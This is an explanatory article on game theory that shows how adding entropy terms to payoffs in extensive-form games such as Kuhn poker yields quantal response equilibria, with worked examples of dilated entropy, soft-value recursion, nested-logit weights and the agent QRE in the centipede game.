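# Entropy-regularised utilities in extensive-form games and quantal response equilibria

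## What are extensive-form games, and what is a quantal response equilibrium?

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of a situation, such as poker, a negotiation or an auction, in which players move in sequence, often without seeing everything the others have done. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a prediction of how people play a game if they make mistakes, but are less likely to make a mistake the more it lowers their payoff. Adding an entropy term, which rewards randomness, to each player's payoff produces a game whose equilibrium is a QRE. Economists use QRE to describe people's choices in experiments. Computer scientists arrived at the same equations partly because games with an entropy term are easier to solve.

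### The game tree

An extensive-form game is played on a tree, starting at the root. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses which branch to follow. When play reaches an ending, every player receives a payoff. Some positions belong to chance, a fictitious player whose moves, such as dealing a card, follow fixed and known probabilities. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) introduces these ideas with Kuhn poker, a three-card game that Harold Kuhn published in 1950. It is small enough to count by hand but still allows bluffing.

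Both players put a dollar into the pot, and a dealer gives each of them one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. Player 1 then either checks (bets nothing more) or raises by a dollar. After a raise, Player 2 either folds or calls by matching it. After a check, Player 2 either checks too, and the players compare cards, or raises by a dollar, and Player 1 folds or calls. A player who folds loses the dollar they first put in. If the players compare cards, the player with the higher card wins one dollar from the other, or two if there was a raise and a call. The six possible deals are equally likely, and each can be followed by five different betting sequences, so the game tree has 30 endings.

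Player 1, holding the Queen, does not know whether Player 2 has the Jack or the King. These are two different positions in the tree, but Player 1 cannot tell them apart and so must behave the same way at both. Such a group of positions is called an information set, and each player in Kuhn poker has six. Games like chess, where every information set contains a single position, are called games of perfect information.

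Most of the theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget their own earlier moves or anything they have learned. Formally, all positions in an information set share the same record of past observations and moves for the player who moves there. Perfect recall is a weaker assumption than perfect information, since a poker player can remember the whole hand and still not know the opponent's card.

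### Plans, moves and sequences

There are several ways to write a strategy for a game tree, and the choice matters for everything that follows.

The most literal is a full plan, which fixes a move at every information set the player has. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has two information sets for each card (the opening move, and the reply if Player 2 raises after a check), with two moves at each. That makes four plans per card and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 in all. Some of these are redundant, because if Player 1 raises with the Jack, the instruction for whether to fold or call with it later has no effect. Leaving out such instructions gives the reduced plans, which for each card are "raise", "check, then fold" or "check, then call". The normal form of the game is a table with one row for each of Player 1's plans, one column for each of Player 2's, and the expected payoffs in the cells. With reduced plans,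 it is the reduced normal form.

The alternative is to list only the sequences of the player's own moves.

| Description of Player 1's options | For one card | For all three cards |
|---|---|---|
| Full plans | 4 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| Reduced plans | 3 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Non-empty move sequences | 4 (check; raise; check-fold; check-call) | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |

Plans multiply from card to card, while sequences only add up. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of Extensive-Form Games*, the slides for the same lecture, sets the 27 reduced plans of Player 1 against 64 for Player 2. Player 2 moves only once in any hand, so no move of Player 2's can make another instruction pointless, and the reduction saves nothing. Nor does it cure the growth for Player 1. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, consider the same kind of poker with *n* cards, where each player has 2²ⁿ full plans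 but only 4*n* sequences. With 13 cards that is about 67 million plans against 52 sequences. (Certain algorithms can work with the huge table implicitly, without ever writing it out, but those are special cases.)

People rarely play one plan with certainty, so a strategy has to allow for chance. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans, from which the player draws one before the game. A behavioural strategy gives a separate probability distribution over the available moves at each information set, and the player draws a move independently each time they must decide. By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can produce the same distributions over endings with either kind of strategy.

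Behavioural strategies are compact, but they have an awkward feature. Suppose that Player 1, holding the Jack, checks with probability 0.1 and, facing a raise, folds with probability 0.8. Player 2 holds the King and raises after a check with probability 0.4. The chance of reaching the ending "check, raise, fold" with these cards is then

1/6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8.

Two of the four factors are Player 1's own probabilities. The expected payoff that Player 1 maximises therefore contains products of unknowns, so the methods for linear and convex problems no longer apply.

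The sequence form gets around this by storing the product itself. Write x(check, fold) for the probability that Player 1 makes both of those moves, given that the cards and Player 2's moves allow it. Here it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. For the Jack, a valid strategy is any set of non-negative numbers with

x(check) + x(raise) = 1

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

The same two lines hold for the Queen and for the King. In the example, 0.08 and 0.02 add up to 0.1, the probability with which Player 1 checked. At every fork in the player's own tree, the values on the branches add up to the value one step up. Dividing a branch's value by the value one step up recovers the behavioural strategy, which here gives 0.08/0.1 = 0.8.

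The probability of the ending is now 1/6 × 0.08 × 0.4, which contains only one of Player 1's numbers, as does the probability of every other ending. The expected payoff is a sum over endings, so it is linear in Player 1's strategy when the opponent's strategy is fixed. If x and y are the two players' sequence-form strategies, the expected payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrix A contains the payoffs weighted by the chance probabilities.

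Linearity also means that averaging sequence-form strategies correctly represents randomising between them. Suppose Player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose between "check, then fold" and "raise". The average of the two sequence-form strategies gives x(check, fold) = 1/2, which is correct because the player uses "check, then fold" half of the time. Averaging behavioural strategies can give the wrong probability. If the raising strategy includes the unused instruction to call after checking, the averages are 1/2 for checking and 1/2 for folding, and their product is only 1/4.

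### Nash equilibrium and the zero-sum case

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Kuhn poker is also zero-sum, so if Player 1's payoff is xᵀAy, Player 2's is −xᵀAy. Player 1 tries to maximise xᵀAy and Player 2 tries to minimise it, and a Nash equilibrium is a saddle point of this expression. At equilibrium, Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand because they have to move first.

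Player 1 has infinitely many ways to reach that value. In one family of equilibria, Player 1 can bluff with the Jack at any rate from never to one time in three, as long as the other probabilities in the strategy change to match. Some moves, such as calling with the Jack, have probability zero. Ling and colleagues, who wanted to infer a game's payoffs from its players' observed moves, list both features as reasons to avoid Nash equilibrium. The model cannot account for a player who makes a move with probability zero, and having many equilibria leaves it unclear which one to fit. They add that Nash strategies can change abruptly after a tiny change in payoffs.

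### From best responses to noisy ones

Psychologists treated choice as partly random before game theorists did. Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s, for example, modelled experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. The subjects' answers followed the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*). Replacing intensity with expected payoff gives a model of imperfect decisions.

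The most common version is the logit response. A player facing options with expected payoffs u(a) chooses option a with probability

p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number τ > 0 is the temperature. Much of the economics literature uses the precision λ = 1/τ instead. If one of two options is worth a dollar more than the other, a player with τ = 1 picks it about 73% of the time. With τ = 5 the figure is 55%, and with τ = 0.5 it is 88%. Only differences in payoff matter, so adding a constant to every option changes nothing. Luce's simplest rule, which makes probabilities proportional to the payoffs themselves, lacks this property and breaks down when payoffs are negative.

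Shannon entropy measures how random such a choice is:

H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a).

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log *n*, when all *n* options are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a 50–50 choice has entropy 0.69 and a 90–10 choice has 0.33. The logit response is exactly the choice that maximises expected payoff plus τ times entropy.

In a game, the expected payoffs depend on what the other players do, and they are noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, closed the loop. They defined a QRE as a fixed point: every player makes a noisy response to the others' actual behaviour, noise included. For a two-player zero-sum game in table form, with x and y now standing for probabilities over the rows and columns, the logit version is

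x_i ∝ exp((Ay)_i/τ),  y_j ∝ exp(−(Aᵀx)_j/τ),

with each side scaled to add up to one. Both conditions have to hold at once. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists, although a game can have several.

Players in a QRE hold correct beliefs about how others play, including their errors, but make errors themselves when acting on those beliefs. QRE also applies to games that are not zero-sum, such as one that Goeree and colleagues analyse. Two people each choose to insist or to yield. If exactly one of them insists, that person gets 6 and the other gets 2; otherwise both get nothing. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each yields with probability 1/4, which makes the other indifferent. But an indifferent logit player yields half of the time, whatever the temperature τ, so the belief that the other yields with probability 1/4 would be wrong. At τ = 2.5, the equilibrium probability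 of yielding is about 0.39. If the other person yields that often, insisting pays 1.12 more than yielding, and a logit player responds by yielding with the same probability, 0.39.

In this game, the players yield with probability 0.48 at temperature τ = 25 and 0.28 at τ = 0.25. In general, as τ goes to infinity, payoffs stop mattering and players choose uniformly among the options to which the logit rule applies. As τ goes to zero, responses approach best responses and QREs approach Nash equilibria, though only some of them. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that for almost all games the logit version selects a single Nash equilibrium.

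The QRE of an extensive-form game depends on what counts as an option. Applying the logit response to complete plans in the reduced normal form gives the reduced-normal-form QRE. Applying it separately at each information set gives the agent QRE (AQRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). The two in general make different predictions.

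### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Algorithms for large games start from some strategy and improve it over many rounds, so researchers need ways to measure their progress. Regret, which applies to a single learner, is the total payoff that the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the total the learner earned. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average regret per round then approaches zero.

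Exploitability applies to a pair of strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game it is

max_x′ x′ᵀAy − min_y′ xᵀAy′,

the amount that the two players could gain in total if each switched to a best response while the other stood still. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

The regularised gap is the same quantity with xᵀAy replaced by xᵀAy + τH₁(x) − τH₂(y), where H₁ and H₂ are the players' entropy terms. Player 2's term has a minus sign because the expression is Player 1's payoff. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*, use this gap to track how quickly their method computes a QRE. A regularised gap of zero does not imply zero exploitability, because players at a QRE with τ above zero still make mistakes, and an opponent who makes none can usually profit from them.

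Finally, one can measure either the last iterate, which is the strategy an algorithm is playing now, or the average iterate, which is the average of all the strategies it has played so far. The choice matters because two programs learning rock-paper-scissors can cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely, while their average strategies settle at playing each move one third of the time. In a game tree, Farina and colleagues take the average in sequence form, where it corresponds to mixing the strategies.

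## Why does adding entropy to utilities produce a quantal response equilibrium?

If a player's utility is expected payoff plus τ times entropy, the player's best response is a logit response. In an equilibrium of the game with these utilities, every player therefore makes a logit response to the others, which is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of the original game. The proof for a single decision takes a few lines and carries over almost unchanged to two-player normal-form games. Extensive-form games need more care because there are several reasonable ways to define a strategy's entropy, and they lead to different equilibria.

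### A single decision

Suppose a player faces options with expected payoffs u(a) and chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ_a p(a)u(a) − τ Σ_a p(a) log p(a).

The second part is τH(p), the reward for entropy. The probabilities have to add up to one, so give this constraint a Lagrange multiplier μ and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

u(a) − τ log p(a) − τ − μ = 0.

Rearranging gives p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) × exp(−1 − μ/τ). The last factor is the same for every option, so p(a) is proportional to exp(u(a)/τ), which is the logit response.

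The calculation omits the constraint p(a) ≥ 0, which is unnecessary because the slope of −p log p becomes infinite as p approaches zero. A player who gives an option zero probability would therefore always gain by giving it a small positive probability, however bad the option is.

To see that this really is the maximum, write p* for the logit response and let

V = τ log Σ_b exp(u(b)/τ).

Then u(a) = V + τ log p*(a) for every option. Substituting this into the player's objective gives, for any probabilities p,

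Σ_a p(a)u(a) + τH(p) = V − τ Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/p*(a)).

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p is from p*. It is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so the logit response is the only maximiser. V, the soft value of the decision, is the most the player can get when both payoff and entropy count.

For example, take two options worth 1 and 0, with τ = 1. The player chooses the better one with probability 0.731, which gives an expected payoff of 0.731 and an entropy of 0.582. Their sum is the soft value, log(e + 1) = 1.313. With *n* options, the soft value lies between the best payoff and the best payoff plus τ log *n*. Two options that are each worth 1 have a soft value of 1 + τ log 2, even though the player cannot earn more than 1 from them. In a game tree, this bonus for having more options changes the player's earlier choices.

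The same objective is common in reinforcement learning. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy that maximises this objective "soft-optimal" and defines a QRE as a pair of policies, each soft-optimal against the other.

### Two players and a table

In a two-player zero-sum game in table form, adding both players' entropy terms gives the problem

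max_x min_y xᵀAy + τH(x) − τH(y).

*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) starts from this form. If Player 2's strategy y is fixed, τH(y) is constant, so Player 1 faces a single decision where row i has payoff (Ay)_i, and the best response is x_i ∝ exp((Ay)_i/τ). Similarly, Player 2's best response to a fixed x is y_j ∝ exp(−(Aᵀx)_j/τ). A saddle point is a pair (x, y) that satisfies both conditions, which are the equations of the logit QRE.

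Player 2's entropy lowers Player 1's utility only to keep the game zero-sum. If each player received just their own payoff plus their own entropy reward, their best responses would not change, so the equilibrium would not change either.

There is only one such equilibrium for each τ > 0. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both QREs. Taking logarithms of Player 1's condition gives τ log x = Ay plus a constant, and likewise for x′ and y′. Subtract one equation from the other and multiply by x − x′. The entries of x − x′ add up to zero, so the constants drop out:

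τ(x − x′)ᵀ(log x − log x′) = (x − x′)ᵀA(y − y′).

Player 2's condition gives

τ(y − y′)ᵀ(log y − log y′) = −(x − x′)ᵀA(y − y′).

When the two lines are added, the right-hand sides cancel. The left-hand side is a sum of terms like (s − t)(log s − log t), each of which is positive unless s = t. The sum is zero, so x = x′ and y = y′. The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum, and other games can have several QREs. The argument also works only when τ is positive. At τ = 0 the left-hand side is zero for all strategies, which is consistent with Kuhn poker having infinitely many Nash equilibria.

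A small example shows how the two players' entropy terms interact. Let Player 1's payoffs be

A = [[3, −1], [−1, 1]],

and let p and q be the probabilities with which Player 1 plays the first row and Player 2 plays the first column. The first row pays 4q − 1 and the second pays 1 − 2q, so the first has an advantage of 6q − 2. For Player 2, the first column costs 6p − 2 more than the second. The QRE therefore solves

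log(p/(1 − p)) = (6q − 2)/τ,  log(q/(1 − q)) = −(6p − 2)/τ.

At the Nash equilibrium both advantages are zero, so p = q = 1/3.

| Temperature τ | Player 1 plays first row (p) | Player 2 plays first column (q) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.472 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.046 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

At τ = 1, the reward for randomness moves Player 1 from 1/3 towards 1/2, but Player 2 moves from 1/3 to 0.311 and is less random than in the Nash equilibrium. Because Player 1 now plays the first row more often than in the Nash equilibrium, the first column gives Player 2 an expected payoff 0.80 lower than the second, and avoiding that loss outweighs the entropy gained by randomising more. At τ = 10, Player 1 plays the first row with probability above 1/2, because Player 2's near-random play makes that row the better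 one. A QRE therefore differs from a Nash equilibrium with uniform noise mixed in, because each player responds to the other's noise as well as adding their own.

### Measuring randomness in a tree

The probabilities in a player's sequence-form strategy x overlap. In Kuhn poker, for example, the probability of checking includes both the probability of checking then folding and the probability of checking then calling. Adding up −x log x over all sequences would therefore count some of the randomness more than once.

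Dilated entropy avoids this by taking the ordinary entropy of the choice at each information set and weighting it by the probability that the player's own moves lead there:

D(x) = Σ_I x(σ_I)H(p_I) = −Σ_I Σ_a x(I, a) log(x(I, a)/x(σ_I)).

Here I runs over the player's information sets, p_I is the player's behaviour at I, and x(σ_I) is the probability of the player's own earlier moves on the way to I (or 1 if there are none). The product x(σ_I)p_I(a) is x(I, a). The weights leave out the probabilities of chance events and the opponent's moves, so an information set's weight isn't reduced if the cards rarely lead to it.

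Take again the player who, holding the Jack, checks with probability 0.1 and then folds to a raise with probability 0.8. The opening choice has an entropy of 0.325 and the reply has an entropy of 0.500, so the dilated entropy for this card is

0.325 + 0.1 × 0.500 = 0.375.

The player follows the reduced plans "raise", "check, then fold" and "check, then call" with probabilities 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, whose ordinary entropy is also 0.375. The two values match because of the chain rule for entropy, under which the uncertainty about the whole plan equals the uncertainty about the first move plus the uncertainty about the second move, weighted by the probability of reaching it.

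Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, use a rearrangement that makes the overlap visible. The branch values at each fork add up to the value one step up, so the terms regroup into

D(x) = −Σ_{I,a} (1 − m(I, a)) x(I, a) log x(I, a),

where m(I, a) is the number of the player's own information sets that can come directly after the move. With the Jack, checking leads to one further information set, so its coefficient is zero and only the three complete plans contribute. If a move can lead to two or more information sets, its coefficient is negative, which looks as though it could spoil the concavity that the optimisation relies on. It does not, because on valid strategies the regrouped sum is still equal to D(x), which is concave.

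Player 1 makes separate decisions with the Jack, the Queen and the King, and dilated entropy adds up their contributions. If the player randomises independently for each card, this sum equals the entropy of the mixture over the 27 reduced plans for all three cards. A player could also correlate these choices, for instance by bluffing with the Jack only in plans that fold with the Queen. Nobody could detect the correlation from play, since the player holds only one card per hand, but it would lower the entropy of the mixture. So D(x) is the highest entropy that any mixture over reduced plans can have while producing the behaviour x.

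### Solving a tree from the leaves upward

The regularised problem for a two-player zero-sum tree looks the same as the one for a table:

max_x min_y xᵀAy + τD₁(x) − τD₂(y),

where x and y are now sequence-form strategies and D₁ and D₂ are the players' dilated entropies. As before, the first job is to find one player's best response when the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

Let r(I, a) be the part of the player's expected payoff that comes from endings where a at I was the player's last move. Each ending counts with the probability that chance and the opponent do their part in reaching it. The player's total is then the sum of x(I, a)r(I, a), plus the entropy reward and a constant for any hands that end before the player moves. Now work backwards through the tree:

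Q(I, a) = r(I, a) + Σ_J V(J),

V(I) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(I, a)/τ),

p_I(a) = exp((Q(I, a) − V(I))/τ).

The sum over J covers the player's own information sets that can come directly after the move. No such sets follow the player's last decisions, so Q is just r there, and each of these decisions is the single-choice problem solved above. Its soft value then enters Q at the decision before it, and so on back to the start of the game.

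This works because all payoffs and entropy terms after a move are multiplied by x(I, a). This factor changes how much later decisions matter to the total, but not which choice is best once the player reaches them. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2019) uses this recursion as the inner step of a faster solver. One pass up the tree computes the soft values, and one pass down multiplies the move probabilities to get the sequence form.

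Suppose again that Player 1 holds the Jack in Kuhn poker. With the King, Player 2 always raises after a check and always calls a raise. With the Queen, Player 2 always checks after a check and calls a raise one time in three. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6.

- Raising with the Jack loses 2 against the King and breaks even on average against the Queen, so r(raise) = −1/3.
- Checking loses 1 at once if Player 2 has the Queen, so r(check) = −1/6.
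- If Player 2 has the King and raises, folding loses 1 and calling loses 2, so r(fold) = −1/6 and r(call) = −1/3.

At τ = 0.1, the decision between folding and calling has a soft value of −0.149, and the player folds with probability 0.84. Adding −0.149 to the −1/6 from checking gives Q(check) = −0.316, while Q(raise) = −0.333, so the player checks with probability 0.543. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.457 for "raise", 0.457 for "check, then fold" and 0.086 for "check, then call".

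A logit response over the three complete plans gives the same probabilities. The plans' expected payoffs are −1/3, −1/3 and −1/2, so their weights at τ = 0.1 are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.189, and the probabilities are 0.457, 0.457 and 0.086.

### Why the two calculations always agree

Ling and colleagues proved in 2018 that the solution of the regularised tree game always gives the same probabilities over endings as the reduced-normal-form QRE. They fixed τ = 1, but dividing all payoffs by τ extends the result to every other temperature.

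The shortest way to see why is to look at the denominator of the logit response over plans, which is the sum of exp(payoff/τ) over all of them. A plan's payoff is the sum of r(I, a) over the moves it contains (plus a constant that cancels), so exp(payoff/τ) is a product with one factor for each move. Let Z(I) be the sum of these products over all reduced plans for the part of the tree that starts at I. Such a plan consists of a move a at I and then, separately, a plan for each information set J that can follow. Every combination is allowed, so

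Z(I) = Σ_a exp(r(I, a)/τ) × Π_J Z(J).

In Kuhn poker, the sum over Player 1's 27 reduced plans is Z(Jack) × Z(Queen) × Z(King). Each factor is a sum of three terms, so the product expands into 27 terms, one for each plan.

Now take the logarithm and multiply by τ. The products turn into sums, and the equation becomes

τ log Z(I) = τ log Σ_a exp((r(I, a) + Σ_J τ log Z(J))/τ).

This is the soft-value recursion, where V(I) = τ log Z(I) is the soft value at I and Z(I) is the exponential sum over plans.

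The move probabilities agree too. Among the plans that reach I, the share that goes on to choose a is the total weight of the plans that reach I and choose a, divided by the total weight of the plans that reach I. Both totals contain the same factor for the moves leading to I and for decisions elsewhere in the tree. It cancels and leaves

exp(r(I, a)/τ) × Π_J Z(J) / Z(I) = exp((Q(I, a) − V(I))/τ),

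which is p_I(a). So for any fixed strategy of the opponent, the logit response over reduced plans and the best response with dilated entropy produce the same behaviour at every information set. If each player is best-responding in one version of the game, they are also best-responding in the other, and the equilibria coincide.

Ling and colleagues' own proof uses entropies instead of exponential sums. It starts near the bottom of the tree, at a move followed only by the player's final decisions, and replaces those decisions with a single choice among all their combinations. Joint entropy is highest when the choices are independent, and it then equals the sum of the separate entropies, so the replacement does not change the best behaviour. Repeating this step reduces the tree to the reduced normal form.

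The factorisation also appears in research on online learning. The multiplicative weights algorithm gives each plan a weight proportional to the exponential of its past payoffs. *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (2022) uses the same product-and-sum recursion to run this algorithm over all of a tree's reduced plans in time proportional to the number of sequences. *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent* (2022) proves that the algorithm produces the same strategies, round by round, as online mirror descent with dilated entropy. Mirror descent improves a strategy in small steps and measures the size of each step with a chosen function, here dilated entropy.

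The uniqueness argument for normal-form games also applies to two-player zero-sum extensive-form games, because dilated entropy is strictly concave. Sokota and colleagues state this in terms of strong monotonicity, a property their convergence proof uses.

### A tree with three equal outcomes

In a tree with one player, the player can stop and receive 1, or continue and then pick left or right, receiving 1 either way. At τ = 1, the second decision has a soft value of log(2e) ≈ 1.693, so the weights at the first decision are e for stopping and exp(log(2e)) = 2e for continuing. The player stops with probability 1/3, continues with probability 2/3, and then picks left or right with equal probability, so each outcome has probability 1/3.

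The reduced normal form has three plans ("stop", "continue, then left" and "continue, then right"), and each has a payoff of 1. The logit response also gives each plan probability 1/3.

This result depends on using reduced plans. Full plans also specify a choice at the second decision in case the player stops at the first, so two of the four plans would be copies of "stop". Each plan would have probability 1/4, and the player would stop half of the time. Deleting the duplicate doesn't change what the player can do or earn, but it lowers the logit probability of stopping from 1/2 to 1/3. Dilated entropy gives the answer for the table without duplicates because it puts no weight on randomness at decisions that the player's own earlier moves rule out.

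The prediction of 1/3 is debatable, because splitting one option into two near-copies makes a logit player choose it more often. A well-known objection to the logit rule, which Ling and colleagues retell in their 2019 paper, uses an example with the same structure as this tree. A traveller can take a car, a red bus or a blue bus and likes all three equally. The logit rule gives each a probability of 1/3. But the colour of a bus should not matter, so one would expect the traveller to take the car half of the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

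### Unequal weights give a different equilibrium

Economists who model consumer choice deal with the bus problem by grouping similar options. In a nested logit model, the person first chooses a group and then an option within it, and the two choices can have different temperatures. Ling and colleagues (2019) brought this idea to game trees by giving each information set its own weight τ_I:

max_x min_y xᵀAy + Σ_I τ_I x(σ_I)H(p_I) − Σ_J τ_J y(σ_J)H(p_J),

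where I now runs over Player 1's information sets and J over Player 2's. They call the unique solution the nested-logit QRE. The recursion stays the same except that each information set uses its own temperature.

In the stop-or-continue tree, let the first decision have weight τ₁ and the second τ₂. The second decision has a soft value of 1 + τ₂ log 2, so the advantage of continuing is τ₂ log 2, and the player stops with probability

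1/(1 + 2^(τ₂/τ₁)).

With equal weights, the probability of stopping is 1/3. It is 0.414 if the second weight is half the first, and 0.2 if the second weight is twice the first. As the second weight goes to zero, the probability approaches 1/2, the answer most people would expect in the bus example.

All three reduced plans have a payoff of 1, so a logit response over them assigns probability 1/3 to stopping, whatever the overall temperature τ. A player with unequal weights who stops with probability 0.414 is therefore not playing a reduced-normal-form QRE of this game at any τ.

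Ling and colleagues use the extra weights to describe players who are more careful at some stages of a game than at others, and they learn the weights from the players' moves. They also point out that changing the payoffs cannot replace the weights. In a symmetric version of rock-paper-scissors with different rewards for different winning moves, a strong player and a weak player have different temperatures and so play differently in equilibrium. If their temperatures were equal, they would have the same equilibrium strategy under any symmetric payoffs.

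The usual nested logit model has no chance moves, whereas a card player needs a decision for every card they might receive. Ling and colleagues handle this by imagining that the player fills in a complete plan one card at a time, first deciding what to do with the Jack, then with the Queen, and so on. Each stage is a level of the nesting, with its own temperatures. The choice for the Queen is the same problem whatever the player has decided for the Jack, so every copy of it in this larger tree has the same solution, and the result agrees with the recursion.

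Algorithm designers have used unequal weights for a different reason, to solve games faster. Many fast game-solving methods take repeated small steps and need a strongly curved function on the set of strategies, either to smooth the problem or to measure the length of a step. *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (2017) sets the weights in the dilated entropy by a recurrence up the tree, chosen to guarantee enough curvature. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) describes a "balanced" version that divides each term by the probability of reaching that point in the tree under a particular exploration strategy.

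Such weights change the equilibrium if they are part of the players' utilities. If they only determine how an algorithm measures its steps, the algorithm can still approach the equal-weight solution. Weights that grow with the size of the tree below a decision are larger at early decisions than at late ones. In the stop-or-continue tree, a weight of 2 at the first decision and 1 at the second makes the player stop with probability 0.414 instead of 0.333. Finding the reduced-normal-form QRE therefore requires equal weights in the objective, even if other weights would make the problem easier to solve.

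Equal weights may not slow these methods much. In *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*, Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024) studied a ratio in the methods' performance guarantees: the size of the strategy set, as measured by the chosen function, divided by the function's minimum curvature. A smaller ratio gives a better guarantee. Earlier curvature bounds covered only weights that grew with the tree below. Fan and colleagues measured distances between strategies in a way that follows the structure of the tree, and showed that with all weights equal to one the ratio is at most the logarithm of the number of reduced plans. For Player 1 in Kuhn poker, that is log 27, or about 3.3. They also proved that no other function can improve the ratio by more than logarithmic factors. These guarantees are for the worst case when players learn the payoffs of all their options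 after each round, so other weights could still be faster on a particular game.

### More than two players

The proof that the exponential sum factorises applies to one player at a time, with everyone else's strategies fixed, so it holds for any number of players and does not require payoffs to sum to zero. The other players enter only through r(I, a), which in a game with more players contains the product of all their sequence probabilities.

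Hou and colleagues worked this out for any finite game with perfect recall, in a somewhat more general form. In their version, each player starts from a reference distribution over plans and responds with probabilities proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(payoff/τ),

where the payoff is against opponents whose strategies include small forced mistakes. The mistakes ensure that, as τ and the mistakes go to zero together, the equilibria approach a Nash equilibrium that is "normal-form perfect", meaning that its strategies remain optimal against some sequence of ever smaller mistakes by the others. Hou and colleagues proved that a sequence-form strategy profile is an equilibrium of the corresponding game with relative dilated entropy if and only if it produces a QRE of this general kind in the reduced normal form. With no mistakes and a uniform reference, it is the ordinary logit QRE.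 They use the result to trace equilibria as the temperature changes without ever writing out the table of plans.

Their proof uses the same recursion, with the reference probabilities as extra factors. Many mixtures over plans can lead to the same behaviour, but the proof also shows that only the one in which the player randomises independently at each information set satisfies the QRE equations. This holds only if the reference distribution has the same independent form.

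The reference has to be uniform over reduced plans, which is not the same as being uniform over the moves at each information set. In the stop-or-continue tree, two of the three plans continue, so a uniform reference over plans gives continuing a probability of 2/3. A reference that is uniform over moves gives it 1/2. With the move-based reference, the second decision has a soft value of

τ log(½ exp(1/τ) + ½ exp(1/τ)) = 1,

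so having two options there no longer brings a bonus, and the player stops half of the time. Replacing entropy with the distance from uniform play makes no difference in a single decision, where the two differ only by a constant. In a tree the constant, τ log *n* for a decision with *n* moves, applies only if the player gets there, and so it changes whether the player wants to.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the tree and its reduced normal form can have several QREs at the same temperature, because the cancellation that ruled out a second equilibrium no longer occurs. Each player still has exactly one best response to any given strategies of the others, and the theorem matches the QREs of the tree one to one with those of the reduced normal form.

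## How does the result differ from the agent quantal response equilibrium?

In the reduced-normal-form QRE, a player makes one noisy choice among complete plans, whereas in the agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) the player makes a new noisy choice at each information set by comparing the payoffs that would follow. The two equilibria differ in whether later randomness counts as a reward and in how carefully players choose at decisions they rarely face.

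### A separate agent for every decision

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* defines the AQRE through the agent normal form, a version of the game in which a different agent decides at each information set. A player's agents all receive that player's payoff, but each controls only its own choice. Each agent makes a logit response to the noisy behaviour of all the other agents, including the same player's later agents.

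Let u(I, a) be the player's expected payoff from choosing a at information set I, given that play has reached I and that everyone follows the equilibrium afterwards. The logit AQRE requires, at every information set of every player,

p_I(a) = exp(u(I, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(u(I, b)/τ).

If I contains several positions, Bayes' rule gives their probabilities.

The condition that play has reached I is essential because, if each agent instead looked at the expected payoff of the whole game, an agent who rarely got to move would have almost no influence on that payoff and would choose almost at random. Goeree and colleagues, including Palfrey, who helped to invent the AQRE, calculate it from continuation payoffs. A player at the last decision therefore compares the outcomes still available, however unlikely play was to get that far.

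They illustrate the method with the centipede game, in which two players take turns to "take" or "pass". In the four-move version, taking at moves 1 to 4 gives Players 1 and 2 respectively ($0.40, $0.10), ($0.20, $0.80), ($1.60, $0.40) and ($0.80, $3.20). If nobody takes, they get ($6.40, $1.60). Players who never made mistakes would take at every move. With logit responses at τ = 1, in dollars, the AQRE comes from working backwards:

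- At move 4, Player 2 compares 3.20 with 1.60 and takes with probability 0.83.
- At move 3, Player 1 can take 1.60. Passing is worth 0.83 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 6.40 = 1.74, so Player 1 takes with probability 0.46.
- At move 2, passing is worth 1.75 to Player 2 and taking is worth 0.80, so Player 2 takes with probability 0.28.
- At move 1, passing is worth 1.27 to Player 1 and taking is worth 0.40, so Player 1 takes with probability 0.30.

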